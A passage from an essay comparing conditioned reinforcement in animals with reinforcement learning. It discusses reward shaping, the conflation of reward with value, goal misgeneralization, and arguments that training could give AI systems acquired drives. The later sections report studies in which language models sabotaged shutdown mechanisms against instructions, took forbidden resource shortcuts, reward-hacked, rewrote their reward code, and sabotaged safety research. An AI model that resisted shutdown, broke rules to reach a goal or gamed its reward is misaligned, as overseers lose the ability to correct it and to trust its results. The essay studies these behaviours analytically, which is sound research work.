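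Outcome devaluation works in the same way. Suppose a light is worth 1 to a rat because food has always followed it, and the experimenter then makes the food sickening while the light is off. The light's cached value doesn't change, because the agent updates a state's value only when it visits that state. The light will therefore still reinforce pressing a lever that turns it on. If the light comes on again and the food follows, now with a reward of −1, the prediction error is −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the light's value falls from 1 to 0.

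A rat that plans may also ignore devaluation at first if it doesn't know that the food has lost its value, as happened with rats that had never eaten their pellets when full. But one proper taste of the devalued food should be enough to correct its plan, even with no lever or light present. A model-free rat would have to go through the sequence with the lever and light again.

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that animals use both planning and cached values, and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning works well early in training because it can combine a few facts about what leads to what. Cached values take longer to become accurate because information about reward spreads back one step at a time. With enough practice they can become more reliable than planning, which goes wrong when the animal has imperfect knowledge or has to take shortcuts.

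This would explain why Adams's rats responded to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. It fits the human evidence less well, because longer training has often failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation.

The two systems may not be separate in the brain, either. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, recorded from dopamine neurons in rats and found that they responded to cues that had never preceded reward but whose value the rats could infer. A purely model-free error wouldn't include this inferred value. The finding also casts doubt on the idea that any cue that triggers dopamine will be a conditioned reinforcer, because Sharpe and colleagues' rats had inferred that pellets would follow a sound but wouldn't press a lever to hear it.

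### How well the theory fits conditioned reinforcers

Stored values explain why rats will learn a new response for a food cue even after the food has become disgusting, which is the most important result on conditioned reinforcement. They don't explain why the banana sound stopped working as a reinforcer when its food lost its value, or the salt lever result. Both findings require the animal to have some knowledge of which outcome the cue predicts.

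The theory also explains why only the one-minute colour kept Auge's pigeons pecking, even though food followed the five-minute colour too. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the colours are worth about 0.90 and 0.59, and a pigeon that doesn't know which schedule is running can expect the average, about 0.75. The one-minute colour is therefore better than the pigeon expected, and the five-minute colour is worse.

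Extra signals for food shouldn't make a situation more attractive unless they bring more food. A signal may raise the agent's estimate of future reward, but the estimate falls again if the signal ends without food. This fits the finding that pigeons showed no consistent preference for a situation with additional signals.

However, the same reasoning does not explain why animals want information, because the positive prediction errors from good news and the negative ones from bad news cancel out. It also does not explain why many pigeons give up food for reliable signals, since an option that delivers food 20% of the time should have less than half the value of one that delivers it 50% of the time after the same delay.

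The model and the data also differ on the effect of delay. A constant discount factor removes the same proportion of value with each second of delay, so a cue that loses half its value over the first five seconds should retain 25% after ten seconds and 6% after twenty. Mazur's hyperbolic rule, with K at 0.2, gives 33% and 20% instead. The hyperbolic curve generally describes pigeons' choices better.

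Like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the basic theory can't explain why extinguished responses return after a rest or in a different place. An agent could treat the new place as a different state, but the modeller would have to specify how the agent recognizes a new state.

Finally, predicting how much an animal will respond requires a rule that converts value into behaviour. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* criticises the whole family of models that began with Rescorla and Wagner for lacking such a rule. They predict the strength of an association, and that a stronger one should produce more responding, but not how much more. The missing rule may not depend on value. When extra rewards weakened the link between an odour and water in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, mice's licking followed their dopamine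 responses rather than the estimated value of the odour. Rigoli adds that researchers have rarely tested formal models of classical conditioning on conditioned reinforcement itself, so much of the apparent support comes from experiments on licking or salivating, in which the animal didn't have to work for a cue.

### Why a high value doesn't make something an end

An agent that chooses by value will head for the states with the highest values, even if those states have no reward of their own. The light's value is only an estimate of the reward that will follow, though an observer may think the agent wants the light for its own sake. If the food stops and the agent keeps learning, that value falls towards zero. If the light had a reward of its own, say 0.2, its value would fall only to 0.2.

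The estimate can stay wrong for a long time if the agent never returns to the light or the designer has switched off learning. The agent would then keep seeking a light that no longer leads to food, but its mistake would be about a means to food. A high or lasting value in the value function does not make the light an end in itself. For that, the light's value would have to enter the reward function, as Rigoli believes happens in animals.

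## What happens when value is written into the reward

A simulated rat that values a light only because food follows it will eventually lose interest in the light if the food stops. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step the light stays on, the rat will seek the light even if food never follows it again. If the rat can keep the light on, it may earn more reward by sitting in front of it than by going to eat.

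Designers of learning programs often deliberately add smaller rewards like this along the way, because an agent may hardly ever find a reward that comes only at the end of a task. They call this reward shaping, after Skinner's method of training animals. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts typically choose these rewards by trial and error.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

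In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned a reward, while the rest carried no penalty.

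Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example, in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back gains 1 per round trip, and if later rewards count in full, it eventually earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

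Such an agent can look very successful by its own score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a program that played a boat-racing game and scored on average 20% higher than human players by going in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the course.

A designer can prevent loops by giving each bonus only once. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action is best. For example, an agent rewarded 10 for picking up a key will take a detour with a penalty of 5 to get it, even if the door is already open.

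Rewarding a language model's intermediate steps causes similar trouble. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that directly rewarding actions such as checking or revising can favour unnecessary steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models padded their mathematics with correct but useless steps without getting more answers right.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

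Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids these problems. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it goes back.

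Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 at the start, 8 halfway and 0 at the goal. The step from the start to halfway earns a bonus of 0.9 × 8 − 5, or 2.2. The step from halfway to the goal earns −8, discounted to −7.2 because it comes one step later, so the total is −5. If the agent shuttles between the start and halfway forever, its discounted bonuses also add up to −5.

This is true of any path, as we can see by adding up the discounted bonuses:

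[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first state, s₁ the second, and so on. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gets the same total bonus. The bonuses therefore don't change which policy is best.

If the task can end, the final states must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Otherwise the last potential would not cancel, and the agent would have a reason to prefer some endings to others. The other potentials can be completely wrong without changing which policy is best, though bad ones may make that policy harder to find. Ng and his colleagues also showed that any other kind of change to the rewards, except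 rescaling them all, can make a worse policy come out best in some environments.

The value function, or an estimate of it, is a good choice of potential. So a designer can safely add value to the reward, provided the agent gets the change in value when it moves and not the value itself for as long as it stays in a state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that gets these bonuses with one that gets none but starts with its value estimates raised by the potentials. Given the same experiences, both agents correct their estimates by the same amounts and, under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, make the same choices. A potential-based bonus is therefore equivalent to an initial guess about what leads to reward, which the agent corrects as it learns. If the designer had rewarded the light this way, the light would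 still be only a means to food.

### Evolved rewards for means

Natural selection may favor more permanent rewards for things that are only means to an end. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for the reward function that would give a learning agent the highest fitness over its lifetime. Their agents lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one point of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat.

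The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one rewarded meals, as expected, but it also gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was thirsty and only −0.01 when it wasn't. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. A penalty of 0.04, the difference between those two values, worked best. With some reward functions, agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

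If agents had unlimited time to learn in a world that didn't change, a reward for eating would be enough, because they would eventually discover that they had to drink. A reward for drinking saves them part of that search. But they still have to learn where the water is, since that differs from one lifetime to the next.

In one experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, agents had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agents' lives. The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward kept opening the empty boxes, so they were ready when food appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that potential-based bonuses couldn't do this as well, because their influence disappears as the agent learns and might have worn off before the food appeared.

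Rewarding a means can also make up for an agent's other limitations. In a second experiment, the agent couldn't see a worm until reaching it, and its planning method took no account of where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It ate an average of 408.7 when it was also rewarded for doing things it hadn't done recently, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random.

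In all these experiments the reward function was fixed at birth, so means did not become ends during an agent's lifetime, whereas Rigoli thinks cues do in animals. But the experiments show that an agent rewarded for some means in themselves can do better than one rewarded only for the end.

### A small mistake with the worst possible result

The thirst experiment suggests that rewarding a means slightly too much may do only moderate harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) constructed a case where the same error leads to the worst possible policy. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what a person wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent tries to maximize.

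Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε, on each step, and then reaches the instrumental goal.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent always goes from there back to the common state.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two. It receives a total reward of 99 over these 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, the best possible average. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, where the reward is −1 on every step.

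The instrumental goal has a negative reward but a high value. An agent already there avoids an average wait of 100 steps, which at 0.97 per step makes the instrumental goal worth about 97 more than the common state. The terminal goal is worth about 99 more than the common state.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

proxy = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

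β is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference, because neither changes which policies it favours. If we set the value of the common state to zero, a β of 3% gives the instrumental goal a proxy reward of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.94. The table shows what happens as β rises.

| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward per step for always moving | Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step of the policy the agent prefers |
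|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1.00 |

Just above 2%, the agent switches from the best policy to the worst. At that point the proxy still rewards the terminal goal about 100 times as much as the instrumental goal, but the agent can visit the terminal goal only about once every 102 steps and can stay at the instrumental goal forever.

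Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, or about 0.2% when M is 1,000 and ε is 0.001.

Potential-based bonuses would not cause this problem, even if the designer used the full value function as the potential. The agent would get a bonus of about 97 for reaching the instrumental goal and 2 for moving on to the terminal goal, then lose 99 when it returned to the common state. If it stayed at the instrumental goal, it would get no bonus and still lose 1 per step.

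### Environments where this can happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make their example so sensitive. Some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their reward is well below average. They expect the same problem in more complicated environments with both properties.

In one thought experiment, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, partly by asking them to put off a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist can't keep earning reward from the cure. But if its proxy reward function also rewards each short delay, the therapist can earn more by asking for one-minute delays indefinitely.

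Marklund and colleagues' closest real case is a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

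### Learning value from people's choices

A program that learns its rewards from people can mix value with reward even if its designer didn't intend it to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will keep cooking vegetables, even though she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

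In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for the rewards that best explain their choices. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip ends and what is likely to follow.

Suppose both clips in every pair show a single step from the same state. The reward of the starting state is the same in both clips, so people choose according to the value of the state where each clip ends. The program wrongly treats this value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

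In the three-state example, people would choose to move on from the instrumental goal, since the terminal goal is worth about 2 more. They would also strongly prefer reaching the instrumental goal to remaining in the common state. Both choices favour progress, but an agent trained on the learned rewards would stay at the instrumental goal. Moving on would gain it 2 for a single step, followed by about 100 steps in a state with a much lower learned reward. With ε at 0.01, the agent stays whenever M is more than about 1.01.

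### Limits of the result

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues haven't proved that the two properties are enough to cause the same failure elsewhere, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

The result also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. An agent that discounts later rewards gives less weight to the long wait in the common state. With M at 100, ε at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the same proxy would make this agent stay at the instrumental goal only if β were above about 12%, compared with 2% for the average-reward agent.

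Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. It requires the proxy to mix reward and value in the same proportion in every state, but a reward function learned from people is likely to overvalue some means and miss others. The damage could therefore be smaller or larger, depending on the means it overvalues and how easily the agent can return to them.

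In some experiments, people seem to judge an action by its advantage, which is how good it is compared with the best action available, rather than by its value. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues noted in 2024 that an agent can use the exact advantage as its reward without changing the best policy. This follows from Ng and his colleagues' theorem, because the advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the value function as the potential. But when Knox and colleagues had agents maximize learned approximations of the advantage, the agents performed poorly in several environments.

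## Experiments on trained networks that pursue means

In the example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent stays at a means because its reward function rewards it for being there. Trained networks sometimes also pursue means for which they were never rewarded. Such a network may have a persisting response, an action that the situation triggers regardless of what the action now achieves. The means may have become a valued stimulus, which could reinforce new behaviour. The network may have a flexible goal and use the means only when it helps achieve that goal. Or the behaviour may reflect confusion about the task.

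### Keys and coins

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents in computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. Agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could use every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

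The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode pursuing the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues report that the agents earned much less reward than in training, but not how many surplus keys they collected, so it is hard to say how strong the preference was. The delay from these detours may also have mattered little, because the discount factor was 0.999 and ten extra steps would reduce the value of the next chest by only about 1%.

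The agents found keys in mazes they had never seen, so they weren't repeating a fixed series of movements. They seem to have had a flexible goal of collecting keys, but this doesn't show that they valued keys apart from chests, because collecting every key had nearly always been the right thing to do in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the task, in which some levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and others have 10 keys and 3 chests. In most levels with 3 keys, an agent rewarded for both keys and chests would behave much like one rewarded only for chests.

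Persistence is even weaker evidence here than in rats, because the networks didn't change during the test, so they couldn't learn that the spare keys were useless. A devaluation test would be more informative. An experimenter could start the agents with keys in hand, train them with a penalty for opening chests, and then put loose keys back in the maze. Agents that pursued keys only to open chests should then ignore the loose keys.

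Langosco and colleagues' better-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is a less direct example than the keys, because the end of the level was only where the coin was, not a means of getting it.

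Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins wherever they were. More varied training can therefore prevent the mistake, but these results don't show how easily an agent that had already learned the preference would lose it, because these agents had varied levels during training.

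The researchers also examined the agents' actor and critic separately. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on those values. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent seeking the positions its critic valued most should have stopped beside the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through.

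Running right was therefore a persisting response. The wall is the better candidate for a valued stimulus, since a high estimate from the critic would let it reinforce new behavior. An experimenter could test this by freezing the critic, removing all reward, and seeing whether the critic's estimates alone train the agent to press a button that brings it to a wall.

### Training on a second goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents with rewards for reaching a different object. Each stage lasted three million steps. They then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

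The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents also continued to favour the colour or shape of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the new goal's other feature gained less value than it would have otherwise. Similarly, animals learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts food. Brown and Young's model of the agents draws partly on Rescorla's work.

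However, the first object didn't appear in the second stage for these agents, so they had no chance to learn that it no longer earned reward. The objects had also earned reward directly, so they weren't means to it. The agents had flexible goals, and their lasting preference for certain features comes close to valuing a stimulus, but Brown and Young didn't test whether an object could reinforce a new action.

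### Old actions under new instructions

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a full devaluation test for a language-model agent but did not run it. As in Adams's work with rats, the experimenter would give one copy of the agent brief training to respond to cues and an identical copy much more training, then make the reward worthless. Because a language model's training text includes descriptions of habits, the agent might reproduce the expected pattern for that reason alone. Schulz and Scheuber therefore also propose disabling the connection between cue and response inside the network, if it can be found, and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again.

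The closest existing experiment changes the goal instead of devaluing it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from recorded episodes and replaced the instructions. For example, the recorded next step on a shopping page might be to select blue, but the new instruction asks for red. The page and the earlier actions stayed the same. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small language model, still took the recorded action after it had become wrong.

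| Simulated setting | Before training | After imitating recorded actions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| Science tasks | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Shopping | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning increased these errors in all three settings, though the model still avoided the old action most of the time. Liu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only on this model. They trained seven models by imitation, and the errors increased in every case except Qwen3-4B in the shopping setting.

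The errors are good evidence of a persisting response. In one case, a somewhat larger model correctly restated that it should put two phones in the safe, so it evidently hadn't missed the instruction, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the recorded episode.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the instructions with "xxxx" and told the models they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81% of its responses in the household setting, 37% in science and 95% in shopping. In the household setting it nearly always acted when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but only 29% of the time when it didn't. This is weaker evidence of habit, because a model may reasonably guess what the user wanted from the earlier actions. Some models wrote that the goal was missing but carried on.

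As in CoinRun, more varied training helps. *EVOKE* (2026) presents 812 pairs of goals that require different actions in the same situation. The starting model chose correctly for both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, and in more than half of its errors it chose the action that suited the other goal. After training that included alternative goals, the model made this kind of error in 6.4% of its decisions.

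Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen the familiar action, either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest. The key fails a fifth of the time by chance, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. If locks change in 5% of games, two failures with the key raise the chance that the lock has changed to 57%, making the hammer the better choice.

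When choosing between the key and the hammer, the models initially gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning, these probabilities were 10% and 77%. The models had become more likely to keep using the key after one failure, when that was still sensible, and to switch to the hammer after two, which is what a flexible goal would produce.

The result changed when the original games rarely showed players switching to the hammer. If players switched in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made the model even less likely to choose the hammer. The old response persisted because training can't reinforce an action that the model almost never tries. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level did learn to switch.

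### Shortcuts and shutdown

Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for many goals, so researchers call them instrumental behaviours. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten language models on office-like computing tasks that each offered a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. In most versions, the rules forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

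Two of the versions work much like a devaluation test. The models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it was allowed and useful, but in only about 0.5% when it was allowed and useless. A model that valued extra resources or continued operation for its own sake should have taken it in both. When the researchers forbade the shortcut but blocked the official way of finishing the task, its use rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Most of this behaviour therefore reflects a flexible goal of finishing the task, with the shortcut as a means.

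In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction. An earlier post on this work, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, points out that models learn in training to get around obstacles to their objectives.

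Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar setting, in which a model solving maths problems learns that requesting the next one will trigger a shutdown. Researchers had told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to allow the shutdown, and it requested the next problem in 84% of 1,000 episodes. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the maths, it complied every time, even when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also always complied with the clearer instructions.

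All three models also complied with every shutdown that came after they had finished the problems. This is like testing a rat after it has eaten its fill. A model that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted even with no work left. The result makes a strong preference for staying on unlikely in these models, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

The Google DeepMind researchers favour the explanation that Gemini was confused about the task, because the original instructions didn't specify whether the maths or the shutdown had priority. In most episodes where Gemini resisted despite the warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A commenter on the post objected that Gemini may have understood that shutdown would stop it finishing, and that clearer instructions merely outweighed this. If so, the model would have had a flexible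 goal. Under either explanation, avoiding shutdown was a means to finishing the maths.

None of these three studies compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show that the training caused the behaviour. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that tests of this kind often cover only one type of behaviour or put models under unusual pressure.

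### Cheating that carries over

Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. In rare cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. They weren't just repeating an action they had learned, so they may have had a flexible goal of getting reward, or they may instead have acquired a general tendency to cheat. Offering them a way to cheat that earned less than honest work could help show which explanation is right.

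In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the effects of reward hacking can spread much further. They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in real coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up this work outside Anthropic's environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effects.

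MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehaviour by adding instructions during training that made the cheating acceptable, though the model still cheated as often. If reinforcing the cheating were enough to cause the wider misbehaviour, the instructions should have made little difference. This seems to count against the view that reinforcement had made cheating an end in itself for the model.

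*Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference* proposes instead that the model infers from its training what kind of character it should be. This would also explain a result from Taylor and colleagues, who trained models to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poetry and found that some then fantasized about setting up dictatorships. Setting up a dictatorship would not help a model get a good mark for a poem, so it is hard to see this as a means that became an end. If the proposal is right, the spread of bad behavior to other situations is more like confusion about the task than like a stimulus acquiring value.

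Teaching a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable may not be enough to stop cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained models on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then gave them 103 coding problems with faulty tests that they could cheat on. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. The instructions a model receives while it is learning to cheat may matter more than what it has already read about cheating.

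## The argument from reinforced heuristics to acquired drives in neural networks

Trained networks sometimes keep taking an action that no longer helps, but the experiments that show this use a few particular objects and tasks. Several writers on AI safety have made a broader argument, that ordinary training could give a network something like an acquired drive. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some means, such as acquiring resources, gathering information and keeping options open, help on many training tasks.
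2. Training therefore reinforces the behaviour that secures them.
3. The resulting tendency generalizes to tasks outside training.
4. It persists when it no longer serves the objective that the developers trained for.
5. It then works like a drive, and the network pursues the means for its own sake.

Someone could accept the first three steps and reject the rest. A network that plans well would also gather resources on new tasks, because resources usually help with those too.

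### Who makes the argument

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, comes closest to stating all five steps. The forecast is about Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do a research engineer's job. Agent-3 might develop drives to learn and to accumulate resources, because both are often useful. It might also come to avoid sameness, as a bored person does, because repetitive situations are often traps. Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the chance that goals of this general kind would feature prominently in its behaviour at 50%, 80% and 50%, but those guesses cover any goal that merely correlated with reward in training, such as making a score counter go up.

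Kokotajlo also describes how a means might become an end. At first, the model gathers information or flatters people because it reasons that this makes it a more helpful assistant. This reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the behaviour. Kokotajlo concludes that the model now has a new terminal goal, one it pursues as an end. However, psychologists explain habit in nearly the same way, and a driver who no longer plans each gear change hasn't come to value changing gear. For the model to have a new end, it would also have to look for other ways to get information when the usual ones stopped working.

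Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that networks tend to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. They compare this with people's desire for social approval, which evolution favoured because it correlated with reproductive success. The comparison shows that selection can favour a desire for a means to an end, but not that an individual can learn such a desire during its lifetime.

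Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes the second step, although it mainly disputes that networks trained with reward will come to pursue reward itself. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The reward strengthens tendencies such as grabbing trash that comes into view. Even if the robot later understands what the button does, it has no reinforced tendency to press it. Turner limits the argument to model-free methods such as PPO, leaves aside the effects of pretraining on text, and doesn't claim that the reinforced tendencies will include a drive for resources.

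Turner and Quintin Pope also proposed shard theory, an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular situations activate. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) notes the similarity to conditioning but objects that the theory omits top-down influences in the brain, which could make people's values depend less on the situations in which they learned them.

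### Means that help on many tasks

The closest idea in learning theory is Skinner's generalized reinforcer, which still reinforces behavior after any one need has been met. By analogy, a tendency to gather resources should survive when one task no longer requires them. It might not survive if no task required them, since pigeons seem to value a general token only for what they can exchange it for.

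A token also looks the same whatever the pigeon exchanges it for, whereas a network may encounter resources as gold in a game, disk space in a coding task and an unspent budget in a simulated office. Training on one of these will strengthen the same tendency as training on another only if the network represents them as similar. This is plausible, because large networks represent abstract concepts. But a network that represents what resources have in common may also represent when they are useless.

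Suppose that picking up a spare tool gains a network 1 point in each of 80 tasks and loses it half a point in each of another 20. Always picking it up gains 70 points, so training will favour this over never picking it up. Picking it up only when it helps gains 80. Training should eventually favour this selective behaviour, but because it adds only 10 points, the network may learn it slowly or not at all.

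*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats training as a process in which a pattern inside the network gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. On this view, a tendency to gather resources can't earn the most reward by itself, since the network also has to do something useful with them. A rival tendency, to do whatever earns reward, is also useful on many tasks. Turner concedes that training on mazes and training on sonnets might both reinforce an interest in reward, while each reinforces its own skills only narrowly. If usefulness on many tasks creates a drive, an interest in reward would be even more likely to become one than an interest in resources.

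### What training reinforces

A network may buy data only because it has learned that data helps it finish reports, as in the signpost account of conditioned reinforcement. Training could then make it better at working out what a report needs without making it value data apart from its use in reports.

In Turner's example, many thoughts lead up to a bite of pizza, including that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends. The reward could strengthen any of them. Similarly, when a network earns reward for a report, training could strengthen buying data in that particular office, acquiring resources in general, or checking what the task requires. Only strengthening resource acquisition in general would fit the argument.

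A network can also plan without a separate planning system. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained by model-free methods behaved as though they were planning, and could solve harder problems than those they were trained on. So a model-free network may have more than a collection of reflexes.

Even if training directly strengthens resource-gathering, this doesn't make resources a conditioned reinforcer. When a rat presses a lever for a light, the press is a reinforced response, while the light is a stimulus that can reinforce other responses. The second premise is about a response, like the press. During training, a critic can make a resource work as a reinforcer by assigning it a high value, but some methods have no critic and others discard it after training. A finished language model may therefore have strong habits of gathering resources but no mechanism by which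 getting them could reinforce a new action.

### From training tasks to new ones

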